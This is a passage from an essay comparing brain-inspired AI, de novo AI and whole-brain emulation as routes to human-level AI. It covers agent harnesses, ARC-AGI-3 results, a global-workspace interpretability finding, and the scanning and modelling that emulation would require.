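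Byrnes and Hanson both rely on the idea that what a biological part does is usually much simpler than how it does it. Hanson applies this to single cells, and Byrnes to circuits and the whole cortex. The crustacean circuit is a problem for Hanson because the same neuron can behave differently in different animals and change over time, so one standard model for each cell type might not be enough. However, an emulation team only has to reproduce a circuit's behaviour, not explain it.

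The circuit also gives Byrnes only limited support. A rhythm is about the simplest output a circuit could have, and nobody can yet specify what the cortex does as precisely as that. Byrnes believes researchers already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence, but he calls this a gut feeling without much justification. He acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the study of the brain to take centuries, but he thinks they often mean the much larger job of explaining every calculation in the brain and the cells that carry it out.

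### 3. Builders can work on modules separately and fill gaps with engineered parts

Eth points out that where neuroscience leaves a gap, designers can write a different algorithm that does the same job. For example, a team that has worked out how the hippocampus stores memories of events, but doesn't know how the brain recognises objects, can use an ordinary image-recognition network in place of the visual areas. The team can also test the memory module on memory tasks before the rest of the system exists.

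An emulation team has less freedom in replacing a missing brain region than the designers of a brain-inspired architecture do. The neighboring regions respond to the missing region's particular signals, and the scanned person's memories of faces depend on how her visual areas represent them. A substitute would have to reproduce those signals closely.

Hanson's *How Good 99% Brains?* disputes how useful a partial understanding of the brain is. Programmers can measure part of a program by its lines of code or by the computing resources it uses. The number of lines roughly reflects how much someone had to understand to write it. Hanson argues that the volume of a brain region corresponds more closely to resources, since activity is roughly even across the brain. In a program of 100,000 lines, 1,000 lines might run a simulation that takes up 99% of the machine's time. Someone who rewrote those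 1,000 lines would have reproduced 99% of the program as measured by computing resources, but only 1% as measured by lines of code.

Researchers will probably understand the simplest regions first. Hanson suggests that the easiest quarter of the brain's volume might therefore contain 1% or less of its "code". People might understand 99% of the volume and still be far from building a system as useful as a human brain. Engineered parts would help only to a limited extent with such gaps, because nobody would have a full list of what was missing.

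Byrnes could accept nearly all of this accounting. In his theory, most of the brain's volume runs a few learning algorithms at a huge scale, and much of the code in the small steering subsystem is for drives and reflexes that builders could leave out. Byrnes and Hanson disagree about whether the small, complicated remainder is necessary for intelligence.

Another answer, from a reader of Hanson's post, is that engineers no longer have to write each ability by hand, because they can choose a learning algorithm and give it a lot of data. On this view, much of the "code" in an adult brain would come from experience. Hanson had partly anticipated this, noting that even a baby's brain seems to have a wide range of capacities compared with most software. The premise therefore depends on the unresolved dispute over innate modules, because the more knowledge is built into the cortex before learning,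 the more parts builders have to copy or replace.

### 4. Research on emulation will produce usable designs first

Bostrom predicts that work on emulation would probably advance brain-inspired AI before it produced even a crude emulation. Participants in a workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, also judged that brain-inspired AI was likely to come first.

The early products of emulation research would be useful even without a complete emulation. A wiring map shows which regions exchange information. A simulation of one region, even an inaccurate one, lets researchers repeat an experiment as often as they like and record every neuron. The nanoscale probes that Eth thinks emulation needs would also reveal how circuits work in a living brain. Even Hanson, who bets on emulation, expects researchers close to that goal to have better data and simulations for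 studying the brain's parts.

The amount of spillover depends partly on which technology required for emulation arrives last. If computing power is the last obstacle, neuroscientists could study complete scans for years before anyone could run an emulation. If scanning is the last obstacle, a complete map and a working emulation might arrive almost together, leaving little time to learn from the map.

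In an online discussion of the 2011 workshop, one participant objected that a good model of a neuron doesn't show how to assemble neurons into a mind. Engineers have understood transistors for decades without learning from them how to write an intelligent program. The participant expected the step from neurons to brain-inspired AI to be about as hard. Another replied that evolution had already adapted neurons to produce intelligence, whereas nobody designed transistors for that purpose. The brain also provides an example of how to connect neurons, and researchers will probably be able to simulate some of its simpler subsystems before they can simulate the whole.

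The reply is good if researchers can work out the algorithm from the connections, but they often can't. The book that Byrnes quotes describes two models of how certain cells in the eye detect movement, which their supporters have argued over for more than half a century. In 2017, researchers published the wiring of a motion-detecting circuit in the fruit fly, including which connections excite other neurons and which inhibit them, but the dispute continued. This would matter little to an engineer, who could base a motion detector on either model. But people had proposed both models long before they had the map. In brain regions where nobody has a candidate algorithm, a map could rule out some ideas without suggesting the right one.

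Brain-inspired AI's lead over emulation might also be short. Eth thinks it reasonable to expect the two fairly close together because they share so many inputs. Spillover would decide the order only if someone turned the new principles into a working system before the emulation team finished.

### 5. Designers who ignore the brain must search a larger space

Only a tiny fraction of possible programs would be intelligent. Designers who start from the brain can search near a design that works, instead of having to find one elsewhere. Yamakawa uses the brain's wiring to narrow the choice of software for the same reason.

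A completely uninformed search would be extremely expensive. Bostrom considered rerunning evolution on a computer. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that a quick calculation suggested this would be unaffordable for a century unless someone made the process more efficient. One reader in the group gave Bostrom's estimate as 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where a FLOPS-year is the work a computer does in a year at one arithmetic operation per second. The reader calculated that $500 billion would buy about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years, too few by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰.

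However, designers can search much more efficiently than evolution did. The same reader pointed to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which calculates how to adjust every number in the network at once, whereas evolution relies on trial and error with random mutations. The reader guessed that this could make the search 10¹⁰ times more efficient, and that quicker tests of each candidate might add another factor of 10⁵. These are rough guesses, but if they are anywhere near right, the search method matters more than the size of the space.

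The history of AI gives another reason to doubt the premise. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over seventy years of research, general methods that exploit more computation beat methods that depend on human knowledge, and by a large margin. Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, took his examples from four fields:

- **Chess:** In 1997, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game.
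- **Go:** Researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using knowledge of the game. About twenty years after the chess result, search succeeded in Go too, helped by programs that learned from playing themselves.
- **Speech recognition:** In a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.
- **Vision:** Early programs looked for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks that learn what to look for have replaced them.

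Built-in knowledge helped at first in these fields, but progress levelled off while computation kept getting cheaper. Sutton adds that researchers kept trying to make programs work the way they thought their own minds worked. A brain-inspired architecture could be another such attempt. Language models have since extended the pattern through scaling, which Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes as making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power.

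Sutton's advice still allows copying the brain. He objects to building in the contents of minds, such as ways of thinking about space or objects, and recommends building in only the methods that can discover them. The learning algorithm that Byrnes attributes to the cortex would be one of those methods, so Sutton's argument counts heavily against the hand-written rules in Soar but much less against copying that algorithm. Sutton also notes that modern vision systems still use convolution, which Arslan traces to the structure of the cortex.

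Hanson and Sutton both think the contents of a mind are enormously complex. Hanson concludes that human-level AI is a long way off unless emulation provides it, because people would otherwise have to understand so many parts. Sutton thinks search and learning can find the contents, so people shouldn't try to supply them.

None of this makes the brain's algorithm likely to come first. If several learning algorithms could reach the human level with enough computation, the first to do so would probably be one that developers already know how to scale. To overtake it, the brain's algorithm would have to be much better at something important. The most obvious such advantage would be learning from little data, since children learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs.

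### How the premises apply to each rival

| Premise | Against emulation | Against de novo AI |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's organisation is enough | No help, because emulation copies the same brain | Some help, because the design has a working example |
| Algorithms take less knowledge than cells | Very important | Little help, because de novo designers need neither |
| Builders can separate modules and fill gaps | Some help, because emulations need closely matched parts | Little help, because de novo designers can do the same |
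| Emulation research produces designs first | Very important | Little help, because de novo designers can use the findings too |
| Ignoring the brain enlarges the search | No help, because an emulation team copies a finished design | Very important |

The argument is stronger against emulation than against seed AI, because it applies whether or not people need detailed scans to find the brain's algorithms. If they don't, brain-inspired AI doesn't have to wait for emulation technology. If they do, emulation research will provide the scans along the way. Emulation would come first only if people could copy a brain before they could extract a usable design from it. Hanson describes how this could happen, but his scenario requires both that the brain's cells be simple and that it have a great many necessary parts.

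The argument also depends on the kind of emulation. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes doubts that even a scan of every neuron and synapse would produce a copy that reported feeling like the same person, which is a reason to expect faithful emulation to come late. A cruder emulation could reach the human level without preserving anyone's personality, so it is more likely than a faithful one to arrive before brain-inspired architectures.

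The argument that brain-inspired architectures will come before de novo AI depends almost entirely on the claim about search, which Sutton's examples weaken. Improvements in engineered parts can even work against the brain-inspired route, because they give designers less reason to copy the brain.

Byrnes defines brain-inspired AI broadly, which makes his forecast easier to fulfil. He counts an AI as brain-inspired if its builders either copy the brain's high-level algorithms or reinvent them. If engineers who knew no neuroscience happened to find the cortex's learning rule, he would count the result as brain-inspired, but it would be de novo AI under a definition based on what the builders used as a model.

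### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey that asked AI experts about possible routes. They invited people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The survey asked which research approaches might contribute the most to human-level AI, and respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of seventeen options. These are some of the results:

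| Research approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Computational neuroscience, as a source of algorithms | 42.0% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |

The groups differed significantly only on whole-brain emulation. Among participants in the artificial general intelligence conferences, 46% chose it, while none of the 29 most-cited authors who replied did. The conference participants gave 72 of the 170 responses, so they account for much of emulation's overall share.

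Many of these experts evidently expected the study of minds and brains to help. They may not have expected a brain-inspired system to arrive first, since the question was about what would contribute to human-level AI, and cognitive science could also inform a de novo design. Müller and Bostrom included the question partly to make respondents think about what human-level AI would involve before predicting a date, and they gave little weight to the particular options. The approaches respondents chose had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave.

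Few respondents studied the brain. The results page on the conference's website, PT-AI, lists 107 computer scientists, 14 people from psychology or cognitive science, and 3 from biology, physiology or neuroscience. Most of those who chose computational neuroscience were therefore judging a field other than their own.

An earlier poll suggests that many AI researchers expected neuroscience to progress slowly. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 110 participants predicted when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. About a quarter said within 25 years, and more than half said it would take over 50 years or never happen. Müller and Bostrom later obtained the votes from the organisers and published them.

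In the 2012–13 survey, neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets each received fewer votes than cognitive science. Developers later combined all three in language models.

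## Whether language-model agents are brain-inspired architectures

Developers have added memories, tools and planning loops to language models, and these look much like the parts of a cognitive architecture. If these agents count as brain-inspired, the forecast that brain-inspired systems will reach human level first may already be coming true; otherwise, de novo AI is well ahead.

### How developers build an agent

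A language model continues the text it is given, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights stay fixed while it does this and it retains nothing afterwards, so any earlier information it is to use must be included in its next input. To make an agent, developers write an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly.

Suppose a manager asks an agent why her company's payroll software underpays night workers. The agent's program sends the model a text, called the context, that contains her request, general instructions and a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that runs code. The model writes some reasoning and then a request to open the file that calculates overtime. The program opens the file, adds its contents to the context and calls the model again. The model might then write that the software may mishandle shifts that cross midnight, followed by a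 request to run a test. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

The context can hold only a limited amount of text. On a long job, the program may drop the oldest text or replace it with a summary written by the model, which developers call compaction. For long-term memory, the program can also save notes in a file or database and put the relevant ones back into the context weeks later.

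Sumers and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, described language-model agents in the vocabulary of Soar and related architectures. Their framework, CoALA, treats the language model as a probabilistic production system. While an ordinary production system such as Soar runs on if-then rules, a language model gives every possible next token a probability based on the text in its context. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises the rest of the framework, in which agents have several memories and can take external actions, such as using a tool, and internal actions, such as reasoning or updating a memory. In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

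| Part of the agent | CoALA's term | Nearest equivalent in Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Working memory | Working memory |
| The model's weights and the program's code | Procedural memory | If-then rules |
| Saved records of earlier tasks | Episodic memory | Memory of past events |
| Saved facts and documents | Semantic memory | Long-term memory for facts |
| Tools | External actions | Motor commands |
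| The loop that calls the model | Decision cycle | Decision cycle |

The match is loosest for procedural memory, because the payroll agent's skill at reading code and its knowledge of overtime law are stored together in the same weights, not as separate rules. The agent also has no equivalent of chunking, Soar's way of learning new rules. After finding the midnight error, it can save a note, but its weights don't change, and the note helps only if the program later puts it back into the context.

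CoALA also organised agents that other people had already built. It fits them well, which shows that their builders had arrived at similar parts. They could have done so without studying Soar or the brain, because any program that works on long tasks needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results and some way to choose its next step. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA describes single agents and leaves open how they should work with one another or with people.

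### Herd's claim

Seth Herd, who studied human thought with neural-network models of the brain for about 23 years, made a stronger claim in a 2023 post, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. He compared a language model on its own to a person with excellent automatic language processing but no senses, memory of events, goal-directed agency or executive function (the ability to plan and stay on task). Projects such as AutoGPT and Reflexion had just added early versions of all four. He called the results "language model cognitive architectures" and thought they were a likely route to human-level AI.

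His main reason was that human mental abilities strengthen one another. Remembering which plans failed helps a person make better ones, and planning well helps them know what to look up. If the same is true of agents, combining a mediocre memory with a mediocre planner could help more than either would alone.

Developers did concentrate on agents, but they moved one of the abilities Herd said was missing into the model itself. In 2023, the surrounding program usually had to prompt the model to make a plan. OpenAI now trains its models to write private reasoning before they reply or use a tool. The program now mainly provides memory and tools, and a benchmark of unfamiliar games has shown how much the memory matters.

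### How much the surrounding program matters

The program around a model, which developers call a harness, determines what text the model receives, what carries over from one call to the next and which tools are available. Any test of an agent therefore measures the model and the harness together.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares the number of actions an AI uses with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's flagship model in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves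 the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. These came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fairest comparison is between scores in the same row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
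| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had suggested an explanation in July, after tests on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

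Astra was slower in the standard harness, which kept a record of its past actions but not its reasons for them. On the games it solved both in that harness and with the adapter, the adapter runs took less than a third of the time and about half the tokens. This supports Herd's view that abilities strengthen one another, since better memory also reduced the amount of reasoning Astra needed.

It is less clear which part of the adapter helped most. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score in the standard harness. At that setting there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction or another feature presumably accounted for much of the gain. ARC Prize changed reasoning preservation and compaction at the same time, so its results can't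 separate their effects.

The ability to play the games came from the model rather than the harness. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so a better model made an even larger difference than the adapter did. The gap between the harnesses may also exaggerate the value of memory in general, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, and the standard harness removes this reasoning, which Astra had learned to rely on.

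The gap also does not show that good memory has to be brain-like. Compaction replaces a long text with a short one, and nobody derived it from a brain circuit. Astra's notes looked more like symbolic AI. In them, Astra recorded game mechanics as logical rules and planned moves in a shorthand such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2".

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes and later added others for combat and for moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened in the game. These programs work as modules. Astra wrote new ones for each game, whereas Soar's designers chose its modules in advance. ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with its human tests, because the human players had no such tools.

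### A workspace that nobody designed

Training could also have given the model inside an agent's harness an organisation that resembles the brain's. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported evidence that it had in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for a counterpart to Baars's global workspace, the shared channel that LIDA's designers built by hand.

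A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer updates a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents what the model has computed so far, and the last layer turns this vector into scores for possible next tokens. The researchers wanted to find which parts of the vector in a middle layer the model could put into words. They measured how a small change to the vector h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final vector at the same position or a later one, t′, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

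J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Multiplying a middle-layer vector by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens. Averaging over prompts lets it pick out what the model is generally disposed to say, rather than what happens to affect the output of one prompt. Each token has its own direction in the vector space, and combinations of a few such directions make up the J-space.

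The most informative experiments changed the contents of the J-space. Given the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers although the word is not in the text. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps redirected the answer 70% of the time. A single swap could also affect several tasks. When the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

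Other abilities didn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced Spanish with French in its J-space. The model then identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Suppressing the strongest J-space contents reduced accuracy on two-step questions, to near zero in the most severe version, but barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. Global workspace theory similarly distinguishes deliberate thought from practised skills.

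The J-space also has limited room. When the model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at once. When the researchers blended the input for two countries, the early layers followed the proportions of the mixture, but the layers from a little over a third of the way through the model settled on one country or the other. The brain's workspace is thought to select its contents in a similarly abrupt way.

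The evidence has several gaps. When the researchers tested whether one swap works across many tasks, it succeeded in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and some of its readings make no sense. Nobody yet knows how information enters the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also found no clearly separate modules competing for access. The broadcast happens in one pass through the layers, whereas the brain uses loops that feed activity back.

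Anthropic published invited replies from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, think the experiments strongly support the claim that some of a model's representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They want more evidence that these representations form a unified stream, and still more that the stream has the structure global workspace theory describes. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced the main results on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a working memory of this kind, but has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace.

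Nanda also gives an engineering reason to expect such a memory. If many circuits in a network need the concept "basketball", it is efficient for them all to read and write it in the same format, just as programmers agree on a standard interface. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, similarly suggest in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that brains and artificial networks may converge on a workspace because flexible thinking requires one. They stress that neither the model's architecture nor its training was designed to produce a workspace.

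Language models are a poor test of convergence, however, because they learn from text written by people. A model might develop a workspace partly because doing so helps it predict the writing of people, who have one. A network that learned to solve similar problems without human data would be better evidence.

Dehaene and Naccache list several things that Claude lacks, including activity that continues without input, a lasting memory of events and a body. A harness partly supplies the first two. Its loop feeds the model's output back as input, and saved notes carry information between tasks. But the loop passes on mostly text, which holds far less information than the model's internal state, and the loop stops when the task ends.

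### What Byrnes and LeCun think is missing

Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to human-level AI. He thinks most of their ability comes from imitating text in which people had already worked things out. A person's brain keeps changing its connections, so a scientist can spend years developing ideas that nobody has written down, each depending on the last. A language model's weights stop changing when training ends. Its context can hold new ideas, but Byrnes considers this a poor substitute for learning them.

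Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues instead that language models lack a model of the physical world that would let them predict the results of their actions and plan. He thinks this model should be learned largely from video and other sensory data, and that they also need a lasting memory. In the design he proposed in 2022, a planner looks for actions whose predicted results score well on a measure that is partly built in and partly learned. This resembles Byrnes's arrangement of innate circuits and learned critics, although LeCun did not set out to copy the brain in detail.

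Results from 2026 count against the strongest versions of both objections. To do well on ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to learn how an unfamiliar world works and plan in it. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and its weights did not change during play. Training on text can also produce a model of something outside the text. Dehaene and Naccache cite a network trained only on written chess moves, in which a researcher found a representation of the whole board.

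Agents have also managed longer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, which takes most people tens of hours, and completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after its training data ended. OpenAI also says that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. If so, the model had no existing proof to imitate. Part of the explanation may be that developers now supplement imitation with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

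LeCun and Byrnes can still defend narrower claims. The ARC games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the model receives them as grids of symbols. Success at them is weak evidence that an agent could learn to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is closer to what LeCun has in mind. Byrnes could point out that a mathematical proof is a clear target in a field with a vast literature. His objection concerns work lasting months or years, in which people have to invent the concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. ARC Prize says it is still considering how to measure open-ended innovation, and it does not claim that Astra is human-level AI.

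A good test of Byrnes's view would be to give agents a subject with almost no written record and let them work on it for a year, with notes but no further training. If they kept building on their own discoveries, weights that change with experience would look much less important. If their progress levelled off once the notes became too long or too poorly organised to use, he would have identified a real limit. Developers might then let the weights change, which would make agents more like the brain in one respect without copying how it learns.

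### Where agents belong

A language-model agent has a cognitive architecture, as Herd claimed. It has a working memory, long-term stores, ways to act and a cycle for choosing what to do next, and builders can replace most of these without retraining the model. The agent is therefore modular in function, but that alone doesn't make it brain-inspired. Engineers trained the underlying model to predict text and then to earn rewards, and they chose these methods because they worked at scale. Current agents are therefore de novo AI, though their designers may have borrowed some parts from cognitive science.

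The workspace finding doesn't change this, because no designer put the workspace there. Even Byrnes's broader definition, which includes algorithms that engineers reinvent by accident, would probably exclude these agents. His definition concerns how the cortex learns, and a trained network could develop a similar arrangement of information through a very different learning rule.

This weakens the forecast that brain-inspired systems will arrive before de novo AI. The forecast depended on the claim that designers who ignore the brain must search a much larger space of programs. But training seems to have produced at least one useful feature of the brain's organisation without anyone specifying it. With agents, de novo designers were also the first to benefit from separating modules and filling gaps with engineered parts, which was supposed to be an advantage of the brain-inspired route.

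The forecast could still come true if agents stop short of human level for the reasons Byrnes gives and the easiest way to build the missing ability turns out to be copying it from the brain. Since agents borrow nothing from brain scans, their success is little evidence of whether a brain-inspired architecture would arrive before an emulation.

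## What whole-brain emulation requires and how far it has come

To emulate a brain, a team has to map its structure, learn how its neurons respond and change, and run the resulting model on a computer. Researchers can now do parts of this work in very small animals. They know least about how neurons change over hours and days, and an emulated person could not learn anything lasting without those changes.

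### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford, distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of what it does, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal version, a system's state x changes at each step according to a rule f, which takes account of the input I, and a second rule g turns the state into an output O:

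x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A program simulates a system if it starts from a similar state, receives the same inputs and produces nearly the same outputs. It emulates the system only if it also changes state by the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states. No program could meet this standard for long if the system were chaotic, because tiny differences would grow until the two behaved differently. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, in which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own random noise.

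*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts the same distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on a woman's diary. The model might imitate her style and opinions well, but if asked about a part of her childhood she never wrote about, it would probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

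They also propose a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation at all. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their review, lists five requirements:

- The model includes nearly all of the brain's neurons.
- It takes its connections from an accurate map of the synapses.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- It uses at least "point neurons", which treat each neuron as one unit without internal parts.
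- It runs at the timescale of neurons' electrical spikes, which last about a millisecond.

In the full text, "whole brain" means at least 90% of the neurons, but on the website it means 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that a model could meet all five requirements and still be inaccurate. It could also be unable to learn, because none of the requirements calls for its synapses to change.

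Sandberg and Bostrom set more demanding goals. A "species generic" emulation would show the full human range of behaviour and capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation would also keep most of the memories and skills of the person scanned. The generic kind is the borderline case that Eth placed between emulation and brain-inspired AI.

### How much detail an emulation needs

Sandberg and Bostrom also ranked models by how finely they divide the brain, from whole regions down to quantum effects. Their scale has eleven levels, some of which are grouped here:

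| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | High-level information processing, or brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity in neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | The spikes of individual neurons, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Ion channels, electrical currents and voltages in different parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
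| 7–9 | Proteins, gene activity, and the state and location of protein complexes |
| 10–11 | Single molecules and quantum interactions |

A more detailed model needs more data and much more computing power, but its builders need to understand less about what each brain region does.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole-brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has "scale separation", meaning that builders can stop at one of these levels and ignore the detail below it. Computers have this property. Someone can emulate an old games console without modelling the currents in its circuits, because the console's behaviour depends only on the pattern of ones and zeros. Turbulent water lacks it, since the smallest eddies affect the largest. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that in the brain, scale separation might occur at the synapse, where a simple formula for a synapse's effect could replace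 its detailed chemistry.

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic, and two thought that some elements from levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. John Fiala, who introduced the scale at the workshop, thought an emulation needed level 4 or deeper to capture what is specific to one brain, and probably level 6 or deeper to capture how proteins and chemical signals adjust neurons. The minimum standard of 2025 is close to level 4. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it an open question how much detail is necessary, and want researchers to settle it in small animals by finding out which details a model can leave out.

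### Scanning the structure

Nearly every map of individual synapses so far comes from electron microscopy, the slicing and imaging that Bostrom described. Researchers cut brain tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image them with a beam of electrons instead of light.

The main difficulty with a human brain is its size. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷. A fast electron microscope images up to 200 million voxels a second, so one machine would take about 80 years to image a mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (djbinder, 2026) multiplies this by 2,400 for a human brain, giving 190,000 microscope-years at a cost of around $100 billion. The memo, by a pseudonymous LessWrong user,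 assesses whether emulation could make the arrival of advanced AI safer.

Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, stretching the tissue to 16 to 24 times its length in each direction so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. In the most advanced demonstration, a microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes collect voxels 56 times as fast, though not yet at the resolution needed. If engineers could reach that speed at the needed resolution, djbinder estimates, the job would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion. A factory-sized project could finish in a year by running 16,000 microscopes at once.

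The images would take up at least a billion terabytes before compression. The wiring diagram extracted from them would need only about 2,000 terabytes, if 100 bits are enough to describe each of the 170 trillion synapses in a human brain.

Extracting that diagram has been slow because people have to correct the mistakes software makes when it traces neurons. In a sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Automation has cut the work sharply. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of mapping a neuron at $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, so the price has to fall much further. One promising method gives each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, which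 lets software match fragments that belong to the same cell.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring in 1986. Nobody has emulated it yet, partly because electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but little of its chemistry. Two synapses that look alike may contain different receptors, and it can be hard to tell whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. When Lappalainen and colleagues modelled motion detection in the fruit fly's visual system, their results depended heavily on getting this distinction right. Expansion microscopy helps because technicians can stain particular proteins in the swollen tissue, but only four to six kinds in each round of imaging, or up to about 20 over several rounds.

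Neurons also influence one another without synapses. Randi and colleagues tested 23,433 pairs of neurons by activating individual neurons in the worm's head with light and measuring the responses of others. Signals often travelled differently than expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they do not touch. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of these signalling molecules and receptors in the worm. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes them.

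An emulation team therefore has to observe neurons at work as well as map them. The usual method, calcium imaging, makes neurons glow when they are active, but it typically takes only 1 to 30 images a second, too few to catch each spike. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while telling each neuron apart. The best results are about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the neurons in the worm. Large brains are much harder to record, because light scatters in deep tissue and the animal has to survive the experiment. For mapping, a dead brain can be stored for as long as the imaging takes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect complete wiring diagrams of mammals long before complete recordings. They want researchers to learn how structure relates to activity in small animals, where both can be measured, and then infer the activity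 of larger brains from their structure and chemistry.

### Responses over milliseconds and changes over days

Some of the rules are fairly well understood. Scientists have spent decades testing equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs from one millisecond to the next, and djbinder expects this part of the problem to be tractable. But neurons also change over longer timescales. A synapse can strengthen or weaken for a second or so after heavy use. Learning makes longer-lasting changes to synapses over minutes to hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days to weeks. Each of these slower processes depends on more molecular machinery, including changes in gene activity and the production of new proteins.

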